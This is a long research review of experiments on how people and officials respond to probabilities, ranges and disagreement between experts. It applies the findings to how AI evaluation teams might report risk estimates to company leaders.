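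An AI company's executives sometimes need to know whether a model might be above a capability threshold. That question is like the freeze warning, and a range of estimates would probably help them answer it. When they are choosing among safeguards that differ in cost and strength, they are more like the bus riders and would probably do better with the whole distribution. However, they would get much less practice than either group. The bus riders learned the result of each choice immediately, and with the best displays their choices improved by about 5 points over the 40 rounds.

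### When the danger is rare

Even on ordinary nights, players in LeClerc's experiment showed signs of trouble with low probabilities. When the chance of frost was just high enough to justify salting, players who saw it as a percentage failed to salt 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for players who saw only the temperature. The players who saw percentages still did better overall, because they wasted less salt on safer nights and protected the roads more often on riskier ones. But people seem to see a 20 percent chance as small, even when the possible loss is six times the cost of preventing it.

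LeClerc then added a rarer and more expensive danger to the later version of the game. On one night, the temperature might plunge to 0°F or below. Only a special salt costing $2,000 would protect the roads, and the penalty for not using it was $12,000. Some players saw only the expected temperature, and some also saw the probability of the plunge. A third group saw how the odds compared with those on a typical winter night (for instance, 13.5 times greater). The chance of a plunge was 10, 17, 24 or 31 percent, depending on the player. The table shows the share of players who bought the special salt.

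| What players saw | 10% chance | 17% chance | 24% chance | 31% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| Temperature and probability | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Temperature and odds compared with a typical night | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

The players who knew the probability protected themselves least. LeClerc treats the special salt as worth buying when the probability is 17 percent or higher, but it was probably the cheaper choice at 10 percent too. At that probability the forecast was 6°F, so an ordinary frost was almost certain and a sensible player would have bought at least the ordinary salt. That cost $1,000, and a 10 percent chance of a $12,000 penalty adds $1,200 on average, for a total of $2,200. By this reckoning, players who saw the comparison with a typical night made the best decisions at every level of risk.

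LeClerc warns that comparisons of this kind can also cause needless alarm. "Ten times greater" could describe a rise from one in a million to ten in a million. An evaluation team that reported only how much a model multiplies the risk of an attack could frighten leaders about something that remains very unlikely.

Each player in this game faced the extreme night only once, and each figure in the table comes from only about two dozen players. The single-number forecast of 2°F was also obviously close to the danger line of 0°F, whereas most single-figure summaries, such as a "low risk" label, don't show how close the danger is. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that probabilities make people careful. An outcome that evaluators call "very unlikely" presumably has a lower probability than any in the table, and people may well ignore a 1 percent chance if they ignore one of 31 percent.

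Research on tornado warnings also found less benefit at low probabilities. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes two studies that compared maps colored by probability with the usual warning, which outlines the area at risk. The colored maps made people more likely to protect themselves where the chance of a tornado was above 50 or 60 percent. At lower probabilities, the two kinds of warning had about the same effect.

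But a range can also make people overestimate a tiny risk. In an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic, people read that a chemical in drinking water gave them a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, and that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. They had been told which value was most likely, so they misunderstood the estimate, regardless of what they would have decided to do about the water.

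### What people imagine between two numbers

A range gives two values, and readers have to imagine how likely the values between them are. In *At Home on the Range*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people to choose among three pictures of what a range meant. The first showed all values as equally likely, the second showed values near the middle as more likely, and the third showed values near the ends as more likely. Most people chose the first or second, in fairly similar numbers, and a few chose the third, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Answers were similar whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for the probability of an event.

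These differences can change a decision. Suppose evaluators report that between 10 and 40 percent of novices could complete a hazardous procedure with a model's help, and leaders would want stronger safeguards if the true figure were above 35 percent. The reported range is consistent with different estimates of the chance that the figure is that high. A leader who thinks all values in the range are equally likely would estimate 17 percent (5 ÷ 30). One who imagines a bell curve, with 95 percent of the probability inside the range, would estimate about 10 percent. One who thinks the ends are most likely would estimate more than 17 percent.

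Being good with numbers doesn't reliably keep people from misreading a range. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to favor the middle of the range. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave people ranges for towns' yearly rainfall in which the middle values really were more likely. The more numerate participants were more accurate overall, but they were also more prone to treat all the values as equally likely. In Dieckmann and colleagues' experiments, adding a best estimate and the probability that the true value lay in the range helped more people understand that the middle was more likely. An evaluation team would need one extra sentence to include both.

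Some people make a more basic mistake and don't notice that the range is about uncertainty at all. Savelli and Joslyn showed some participants the 80 percent range as a bracket, with the best forecast in the middle and a key explaining each number. Even so, 36 percent of these participants mistook it for an ordinary forecast of how the temperature would change over the day, reading the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low.

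The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the picture, a separate line showing the real change from day to night, and a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus sign, but people kept making the mistake. When the researchers gave the same information in plain text, 94 percent of participants identified the forecast high and low correctly. Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people look for one definite outcome because it is easier to think about than several possible ones, and that they stop reading the key once they think they know what a picture means.

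Expertise doesn't always prevent this error. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map of the probability of rain, taking stronger colors to mean more rain. Executives who skim a chart of test results could make a similar mistake, for instance by reading the two ends of a bar as a model's scores with and without safeguards. But nearly all the research on this error concerns weather and climate, where people are used to seeing highs, lows and amounts of rain.

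### Seeing what one wants to see

A bare range doesn't show which values are most likely, so people can favor the ones that suit them. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, tested this in two studies on contested subjects, including climate change and gun laws. People's motivations and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought most likely. For example, someone who doubts climate change could accept a scientist's range for future warming and still assume that the true figure is near the bottom.

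This problem remained after the researchers accounted for numeracy and reasoning ability, so it wasn't only a problem for people who were bad with numbers. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but that their attitudes pulled their answers toward what they preferred just as much as other people's did.

Executives of an AI company have strong reasons to hope that a model is safe to release. If a report tells them only that the chance of some harm is "between 1 and 20 percent", a leader who wants to release the model can treat it as about 2 percent, and a worried colleague can treat it as about 18, without either disputing the report. This is an inference from studies of the public, which measured what people believed about a range rather than what they did next. A leader given a single figure can still engage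 in wishful thinking by deciding that the evaluators were too cautious, but then has to disagree with them openly.

The bias is fairly simple to reduce. It shrank when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear, and in one case a graph of the distribution removed it, according to the food safety guidance. Showing the distribution also helped people in the bus experiment, where it let them find the probability they needed. Evaluators can draw such a graph only if they are willing to say which values they find most likely, and they may be unwilling when the evidence is poor.

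### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may worry that leaders will take them less seriously if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this idea in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, participants read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

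People who saw only the number rated their trust in it at 4.52 out of 7. Adding the range lowered this to 4.31, a difference small enough to be chance, while the verbal statement lowered it to 3.51. Trust in the report's writers hardly changed with the range but fell slightly with the verbal statement. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while verbal statements reduced it by 0.21.

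The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9 percent, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

Verbal statements may do more damage because they don't show how large the uncertainty is. In the first experiment, readers of the vague sentence thought the figure was considerably less certain than readers of the range did. Joslyn and Savelli also cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 percent, and "possible" to mean anything from about 5 to about 55 percent. Two executives who read that a danger is "very unlikely" may have quite different numbers in mind, and a company makes this worse by adding a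 verbal caveat to a verbal grade.

Stating a forecast's uncertainty can even raise trust in it. LeClerc's players rated their trust in the frost forecasts at 2.14 out of 5 when they saw only the temperature, and at 2.58 when they also saw the probability as a percentage. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 784 readers of a weather blog saw a projection of 3°F of global warming, with or without a range of 2 to 4°F. The range raised trust from 3.62 to 3.82 out of 6. The gain was small and these readers were unusually interested in the weather, but the result shows that a range doesn't have to make a forecaster look incompetent, even when nobody can check the forecast for decades.

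Readers should trust a figure less when it is more uncertain, but van der Bles and colleagues found that they were not very good at this. The second experiment halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, or changed the verbal statement to match. Readers thought the figure was about equally uncertain in every case. They trusted it a little more when the uncertainty was small, but no less when it was doubled. Without something to compare a range with, people apparently notice it but pay little attention to its width. An evaluation team could help by showing how wide its ranges were for earlier models, or what width is normal for that kind of test.

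Ranges also leave out some of the doubts that matter most in AI evaluations, such as whether success in a laboratory trial is good evidence of what would happen in a real attack. Doubts about the quality of evidence are hard to express as an upper and a lower value. Researchers have learned a good deal about how people respond to numerical uncertainty but little about how they respond to doubts of this kind, according to *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*.

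## Is open disagreement between experts harder to use than a shared range?

In those experiments, each range came from a single source. An AI company's leaders may instead hear from two evaluation teams. Both teams might estimate that between 1 and 10 percent of novices could complete a hazardous procedure with a model's help (imprecision), or one might estimate 1 percent and the other 10 percent (conflict).

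Most people prefer experts who give the same range to experts who openly disagree, even when the answers span the same values. Psychologists call this conflict aversion. The preference is partly reasonable, because disagreement contains information about the sources that a shared range doesn't.

### What a conflict can reveal

Suppose two teams each tested 100 novices, and one team saw 1 succeed while the other saw 10. If both had run the same test on similar people, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The teams probably ran different tests or recruited different kinds of people, and leaders would want to know which team's test was closer to the real danger. If each team had tested only 10 novices, and one saw no successes while the other saw 1, chance could easily explain the gap.

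When teams give conflicting figures based on judgment rather than test results, at least one team is wrong. If each team says its figure is accurate to within a percentage point or two, at least one is overconfident. Two teams that both say "between 1 and 10 percent" can both be right.

A conflict can also change how likely the values in between are. Suppose leaders would want stronger safeguards if the true figure were above 7 percent. Someone who thinks all values in the shared range of 1 to 10 percent are equally likely would put the chance of a figure above 7 percent at one in three (3 ÷ 9), while someone who thinks one of the two conflicting teams is right, but has no idea which, would put it at one in two. In the second case, neither team believes the midpoint of 5.5 percent.

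It makes sense for leaders to ask more questions when teams disagree, but they would be wrong to assume that teams that agree know more. If both teams took their range from the same trial, the second report adds almost nothing to the first.

The review *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* calls it an open question whether disagreement between experts and a shared range are distinct kinds of uncertainty. Some mathematical frameworks represent uncertainty as a set of probabilities and don't seem to need the distinction. People do seem to make it, however. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the conflicting estimates and the shared range cover the same values.

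### Conflict aversion

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) describes three studies in which people chose between two equally believable sources who contradicted each other and the same two sources agreeing on vaguer messages. People generally preferred the vague agreement and thought the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggested that people may suspect sources who disagree are incompetent or dishonest. He also suggested that they may dislike having to side against someone, which they can avoid when the sources agree and only the facts are uncertain.

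People strongly preferred vagueness to conflict when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflict, perhaps because one of the two sources then offered some hope. They still trusted conflicting sources less, whether the outcome was good or bad.

An AI catastrophe is a bad outcome that most evaluators consider unlikely, so Smithson's results on preference don't clearly predict how leaders would react. Conflict aversion might not be weaker for such risks. The brain-imaging study *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* cites earlier work in which it was particularly strong at very low and very high probabilities.

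A later experiment also found an aversion to conflicting estimates when the outcomes were described as bad. In May 2020, Smithson and colleagues (2025) asked 805 Australians to choose between two imaginary treatments for COVID-19. Two medical experiments had both found that the first treatment worked for 50 percent of patients. For the second, either both experiments gave a range of 35 to 65 percent, or one gave 35 percent and the other 65. Some participants read how many patients would "be cured", and others how many would "remain ill". People were less willing to choose the second treatment when the experiments conflicted than when both gave the same range, and the difference was about the same with either wording.

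Sources that disagree can lose a lot of credibility when people know little else about them. In the first of three experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) showed 100 adults in the United States and Britain predictions from two bloggers about a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. Either both bloggers gave the chance of a good result as 30 to 70 percent, or one said 30 percent and the other 70. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both gave the same range and 24 when the bloggers disagreed.

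The researchers also asked people what known chance of success they would find as attractive as the uncertain option. The average answer was 45 percent when the bloggers agreed on the range and 38 percent when they disagreed. Lower credibility statistically accounted for about a third of this difference, so people may have disliked the disagreement for other reasons too.

### Two forecasts for a port

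These studies show what people prefer and whom they trust, but a leader also has to arrive at an estimate. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, tested whether conflict between experts makes that harder. They asked 130 students to imagine that ports in southern California might need raising because of sea-level rise. Each student saw three pairs of expert forecasts of the rise over 50 years, each pair spanning 10 to 40 inches. Students gave a best guess and a range of likely values, and could win or lose money depending on how accurate their guess was.

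| What the two experts forecast | Average best guess | Average width of students' range | Confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both said 10 to 40 inches | 25.9 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.28 |
| One said 10, the other 40 | 25.1 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.78 |
| One said 10 to 25, the other 25 to 40 | 25.2 inches | 20.1 inches | 3.98 |

Students' best guesses hardly differed between two conflicting numbers and a shared range, so they could find a middle value as easily from either. But they were less confident in their guesses when the numbers conflicted, and offered more to insure their bets against loss. When they later compared the three pairs side by side, they rated the conflicting pair worst on seven of eight qualities, including credibility, completeness and ease of reaching a decision.

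The students' ranges were always narrower than the experts' 30-inch range, and narrowest for the third pair, where the forecasts met at 25 inches. Benjamin and Budescu think the shared endpoint drew students toward the middle. If so, when two evaluation teams' ranges meet at a single value, leaders could become too sure that the truth is near that value.

In a second study, with 937 usable responses from a mostly national online sample, the loss of confidence was much smaller, from 4.39 to 4.23. People's best guess was about 22.8 inches when the experts agreed on the range and 21.3 when they conflicted, although the midpoint was 25 in both cases. Conflict seems to have made it a little easier to lean toward the less alarming forecast.

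The downward lean was strongest when both experts gave ranges and the higher range lay farther from the middle than the lower one. In those cases, people's best guesses were 4.8 inches below the average of the forecasts, compared with 1.4 inches for balanced pairs. Benjamin and Budescu suggest that people may distrust worst-case projections or suspect the forecaster of alarmism. They found no sign that the reactions depended on political identity or belief in climate change.

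Disagreement doesn't always push people toward the comfortable answer. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, found that pessimistic forecasts partly explained why people avoided both vague and conflicting information. Which answer people lean toward may depend on whether they fear being misled by good news or by bad news. An evaluator can't count on leaders to treat the higher of two risk estimates as the prudent one.

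The second study also tested 30 pairs of ranges. Participants rated overlapping ranges much like full agreement, and ranges that were separate or only touched much like outright conflict. Two teams that report 1 and 10 percent would therefore probably look less divided if they reported 0.5 to 6 percent and 3 to 15 percent. That would be an improvement if the ranges expressed what the teams believed, but a team that widened its range just to look agreeable would be hiding the conflict.

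### How much trust does disagreement cost?

Studies of science communication usually test whether mentioning uncertainty does harm compared with leaving it out, not whether open disagreement is harder to use than a shared range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments and sorts them by four kinds of uncertainty: error ranges and probabilities ("technical"), disagreement among scientists ("consensus"), gaps in knowledge, and the provisional nature of science in general.

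Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility and weaker belief, came from experiments on disagreement. Gustafson and Rice found no experiment in which disagreement had a positive effect or in which error ranges or probabilities had a negative one. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly found that a numerical range reduces trust only slightly.

More recent evidence makes the contrast look weaker. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favorable (by 0.12 standard deviations), as did technical uncertainty (by 0.15), and neither affected credibility. Reviews that count how many experiments found harm can make a pattern look stronger than it is, because they give a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

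Other large studies also found little effect. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared all four kinds of uncertainty in one experiment with 2,247 people and found that the wording usually made no significant difference. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies of uncertainty in general and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was not significant in 23 of those studies.

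These results are compatible with the much larger drop in credibility that Zhu and colleagues found, because the studies made different comparisons. A reader's trust in a scientist can stay about the same after an article mentions a dispute, and the reader can still prefer two scientists who agree on a range to two who contradict each other. Participants also didn't know the bloggers and could judge them only by two numbers, while people who read about climate change or food usually have opinions already.

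Like participants in the blogger experiment, lab leaders see particular people disagree about a particular estimate, but they know those people and have seen their earlier work. Disagreement would probably reduce an evaluation team's credibility, but by less than it reduced the bloggers'. Professional insurers have also responded differently to conflicting estimates than to imprecise ones, so the distinction can matter to experts too.

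### Hurricane tracks and cones

How a report displays uncertainty affects whether leaders can see that experts disagree. Hurricane forecasters face a similar choice. They run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives a possible track for the storm. They can draw the tracks separately, in an ensemble display, or summarize them as a cone that shows where the center of the storm will probably go. The cone widens because forecasts for later days are less certain.

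*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared hurricane forecasts shown as a cone with forecasts shown as separate tracks, and found that each can lead to a different mistake. People could misread the cone as the storm's size, so that a widening cone looked like a growing hurricane. Those who saw separate tracks made judgments that better matched the underlying probabilities, but they seemed to give too much weight to individual tracks when judging the danger at a particular place.

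That second mistake is easy to make because a line on a map looks like a prediction. The tracks are only a sample of what could happen, and another set of runs would put the lines in slightly different places. A town under one line is in about as much danger as a town a few miles away that lies between two lines.

A bar from 1 to 10 percent in an evaluation report hides the pattern of disagreement, as the hurricane cone does. The bar looks the same whether ten evaluators all gave that range, split evenly between 1 and 10, or mostly said 1 with a single dissenter at 10. A chart with one mark for each evaluator would show the difference. The hurricane results suggest that leaders would understand the spread from such a chart but might focus on one mark, such as the estimate of the colleague they trust most.

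Forecasters, however, set up their runs so that the density of tracks on a hurricane map gives some indication of probability. The number of evaluators who give a figure is a much poorer guide, since eight of ten may agree only because they share an assumption. The tracks also don't represent people whose competence or motives a reader might question, so these experiments can't show how readers would react to a chart of named experts who disagree.

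### Would an explanation help?

When nobody explains a disagreement, people come up with their own reasons. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked members of the American public why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts from seven subject areas. People who had little education or said they knew little about a topic were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. The most educated and those with the highest cognitive ability were the most likely to think experts disagreed because the subject was complex or partly random.

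AI executives are usually well educated and consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, so the survey suggests two possible reactions. They might accept that a risk is hard to estimate, or they might decide that one team is biased because its members have always worried about AI or want the product to ship. In an earlier Finnish interview study of disputes over food additives, cited by Dieckmann and colleagues, it was the highly educated who blamed bias or self-interest. Both studies recorded the reasons people gave for the disagreements, but neither tested whether a better explanation would change their minds.

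Benjamin and Budescu's first experiment came closer to such a test. All the students read about why climate models are uncertain, and a note with each pair of forecasts explained that differences might reflect the experts' uncertainty about key values. The students still liked conflict least. The researchers also varied whether the two experts had used the same model and whether they had used the same starting conditions. Neither change affected the students' estimates, confidence or ratings. Both should matter to a careful reader, since two experts who get 10 and 40 inches from the same model disagree about something other than how the climate works.

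A general explanation was therefore not enough to remove the aversion, and students seem to have ignored a more specific one given only as a label. The general explanation could still have helped somewhat, since every student received it and there was no comparison group.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether telling people that conflicting sources were doctors would restore the sources' credibility. In their third experiment, 240 people first saw two unidentified sources agree on a range, and then saw two sources conflict. Some learned only afterward that the conflicting sources were doctors. Their credibility ratings fell from 54 out of 100 for the sources who agreed to 39 for those who conflicted, then rose to 55 once they learned the conflicting sources were doctors. Their preference for the medicine also mostly recovered. People who learned this while seeing the conflict still rated the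 doctors slightly lower than the sources who had agreed, at 49 compared with 54. The researchers suspect that this second group had too much to take in at once.

This result compares doctors who disagree with unidentified people who agree, so it doesn't show that credentials reduce conflict aversion. The second experiment, with 195 people, made a fairer comparison. Doctors scored 62 for credibility when they agreed on a range and 51 when they conflicted. Sources with no stated occupation scored 49 and 38. Credentials raised credibility whether or not the sources agreed, but disagreement lowered it by about as much with credentials as without them. AI evaluators would gain little from stating their credentials anyway, since leaders already know them.

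In that experiment, 36 percent of participants still rated the conflicting sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones, and these people tended to be more trusting in general.

There is fairly good evidence that disagreement itself lowers people's confidence, even when they are given some reason for the disagreement. The evidence that it confuses them is weaker, because their best guesses are usually about as sensible as with a shared range. Little is known about how much of the lost confidence a specific explanation would restore, and *Navigating doubt* (2026) notes that few studies compare different sources of uncertainty. A direct test would be to show all participants the estimates of 1 and 10 percent, but tell only half of them that the team that estimated 1 percent had tested a weaker version of the model.

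## How do officials and leaders respond to ranges and dissent?

Most of the people in those experiments were students or members of the public, with little at stake. An AI company's leaders already have firm opinions when they open an evaluation report, and they must answer for their decisions. The closest experiments tested climate negotiators, development officials, insurers and military officers, who resemble these leaders in some ways. Two real decisions on which experts disagreed are also well documented, the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

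### Climate negotiators in Paris

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. About half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C if countries kept their pledges. The researchers then described one path that emissions might follow after 2030, showed the policymakers what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked them to estimate the probabilities again.

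Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90 percent of the models' predictions, with a line at the mean. One group saw only this. A second group also saw a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model.

About a fifth of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and another 61 percent moved toward it. But on average their new estimates were still closer to their own first guesses than to the forecast. Those who started out more confident tended to end up further from the forecast, and so did active negotiators. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may be reluctant to give an estimate that conflicts with their country's position. Some policymakers may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path the researchers had asked them to assume.

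Showing every model's prediction helped somewhat. For any one band of temperatures, policymakers who saw all the dots were roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely, depending on the analysis, to move their estimates toward the models' than those who saw only the box. But the difference in total distance from the forecast across all four bands was not statistically significant. Policymakers found the three formats about equally credible, so showing the disagreement didn't make the science look worse.

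Showing only the outlying models made no difference. That format is a bit like an evaluation report that gives the majority's range and then mentions the dissenters. If the result carries over, it would be better to show leaders everyone's estimate. But the dots represented anonymous models, and leaders might react differently to estimates from colleagues they know.

The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 100 European business students who were about to play countries in a simulated negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved them further toward the models, and the format made no difference. An experiment on students alone would have missed whatever benefit the dots had for policymakers. The student experiments on ranges and conflict may therefore be a poor guide to lab leaders too.

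Senior people can also be careless with probabilities. Only 18 percent of the policymakers gave four starting probabilities that added up to 100 percent, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, cites surveys in which chief financial officers' forecast ranges for the American stock market were, on average, far too narrow. If AI executives are equally sure of their own estimates, they may treat a wide spread of estimates from their evaluators as a sign that the evaluators know less than they do.

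### Do officials notice how wide a range is?

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how much weight 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and workshops run by the two banks gave to new evidence. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a program, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrollment. They then saw two study results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and estimated again.

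A standard formula gives how far the officials should have moved toward a new result. The weight on the result is the variance of the current belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it grows with uncertainty.) Suppose an official expects enrollment to rise by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, the weight is a half and the official should expect a rise of 3. If the study's standard deviation is 2, the weight is a fifth (1 ÷ (1 + 4)) and the official should expect 2.4.

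Participants seem to have adjusted too little for the width of the intervals, giving imprecise results too much weight relative to precise ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the effect was significant in only one of the three main analyses. The evidence that they responded more to good news than to bad was stronger. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, a participant with both biases would have a 95 percent range about 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2 points wide.

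The study found no evidence that policymakers were more biased than researchers. But policymakers started out the most optimistic about the programs and the most certain, even though they knew the least about them.

The width of the intervals did affect how people allocated money. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small fund among cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would take effect. Those who saw wide intervals around the results for cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research than those who saw narrow ones, which is a sensible response to imprecision.

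Vivalt and Coville also found some evidence about how to present a range. In a warm-up question about temperature, adding a confidence interval to an estimate hardly changed how much people relied on the estimate. They relied on it somewhat more when they also saw the range containing the middle half of the values, though relying on it more doesn't mean their answers were better.

A follow-up asked online workers how much they would pay for study results of differing precision, shown with either confidence intervals or equivalent sample sizes. The standard formula implied offers of about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes. An evaluation team could include the sample size by writing "3 of 12 novices succeeded" beside the range.

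### Insurers with two answers

Insurers are used to acting on other people's estimates of disaster risk. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurers, mostly actuaries, to price a year's cover for a home separately against fire, flood and hurricane. Each disaster would lead to a $100,000 claim, and the insurers had estimates of its annual probability from two modeling firms. For one hazard, both firms put the chance at 1 percent. For another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. For the third, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent. The table shows the average premiums (geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers).

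| Hazard | Both firms said 1% | Both said 0.5% to 2% | One said 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged 25 percent more for a shared range than for the agreed 1 percent, and 30 percent more for a conflict. Cabantous and colleagues interpret this as aversion to uncertainty, but averaging could explain much of the increase. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250. An insurer who averaged the figures and didn't mind the uncertainty would therefore also charge 25 percent more.

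The researchers ran a second analysis to allow for this and still found an extra charge. However, they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, the average markup is about $860 when both firms gave the same range and $820 when their estimates conflicted, compared with $630 when both said 1 percent. Insurers probably did charge something for uncertainty, but less than the study suggests.

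The insurers didn't clearly charge more for conflicting estimates than for imprecise ones. The overall difference of 4.5 percent could easily be chance, as could the larger differences for flood and hurricane. The only significant difference was for fire, where they charged less when the firms disagreed, the opposite of what conflict aversion would lead them to do.

Disagreement lowered the insurers' opinion of the modelers for fire but not for hurricanes. For fire, all of the insurers thought the firms competent when both estimated the risk at 1 percent, but only 60 percent did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66 percent thought the firms competent when they agreed and 69 percent when they disagreed. About half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise hurricane risk. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they expect modelers to agree about them,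 while hurricane estimates depend on which climate model the firm uses.

Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on even less data than hurricane estimates. Leaders who understand this may not think less of evaluators who disagree about the risk, although they might if the evaluators got different scores on a routine benchmark.

All these insurers had both estimates. In the real market for wind and wildfire cover, insurers seem to follow one modeler and mostly ignore the other. Leaders may therefore take disagreement into account when they see it in a report, but never look for it themselves.

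### Words, numbers and confidence

US intelligence analysts, like AI companies, often describe risks in words such as "very unlikely". One reason is a fear that percentages would look more scientific than they are and make decision-makers reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel.

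The officials read about proposed operations, including a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. In one version, some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if they were, soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that these chances were 65 percent and 80 percent.

Among the 199 officials who read only this version, support for the rescue raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Numbers raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and military aid, in optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions. Numbers made them less willing to approve the same version of the raid too, but made almost no difference to their support across all the scenarios. The larger online sample did become more cautious overall when shown numbers.

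So percentages don't seem to make officials reckless, and sometimes make them more careful. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps readers who have the numbers can multiply them and see that the raid has only a 52 percent chance of saving the hostages (0.65 × 0.80), which is worse than "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds. An AI catastrophe also usually requires several things to go wrong, so leaders who read a verbal rating for each step could misjudge the overall risk in a similar way.

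Percentages were less helpful to the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, 208 of the officials judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal labels. Friedman and colleagues scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Giving 95 percent to a false statement scores 0.90, while giving it 75 percent scores 0.56. Officials who used percentages had scores about 14 percent worse, mainly because they were overconfident. Their answers were 26 percentage points away from 50 percent on average, compared with 19 for those who used words.

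The size of this gap depends on the method used to convert the words into numbers, and with other methods it is 6 to 11 percent. There was no significant gap among the better half of the estimators. Overconfidence also seems fairly easy to reduce. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. AI evaluators could take such training before they put numbers in a report.

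These experiments compared words with single numbers. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) is more relevant to showing disagreement. It separates how likely something is from how confident analysts are, and divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. Officials at the National War College took each of these into account separately when they evaluated hypothetical decisions. This is good evidence that experienced officials notice a statement about the range of opinion and don't just read it as a higher or lower probability, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions as a result.

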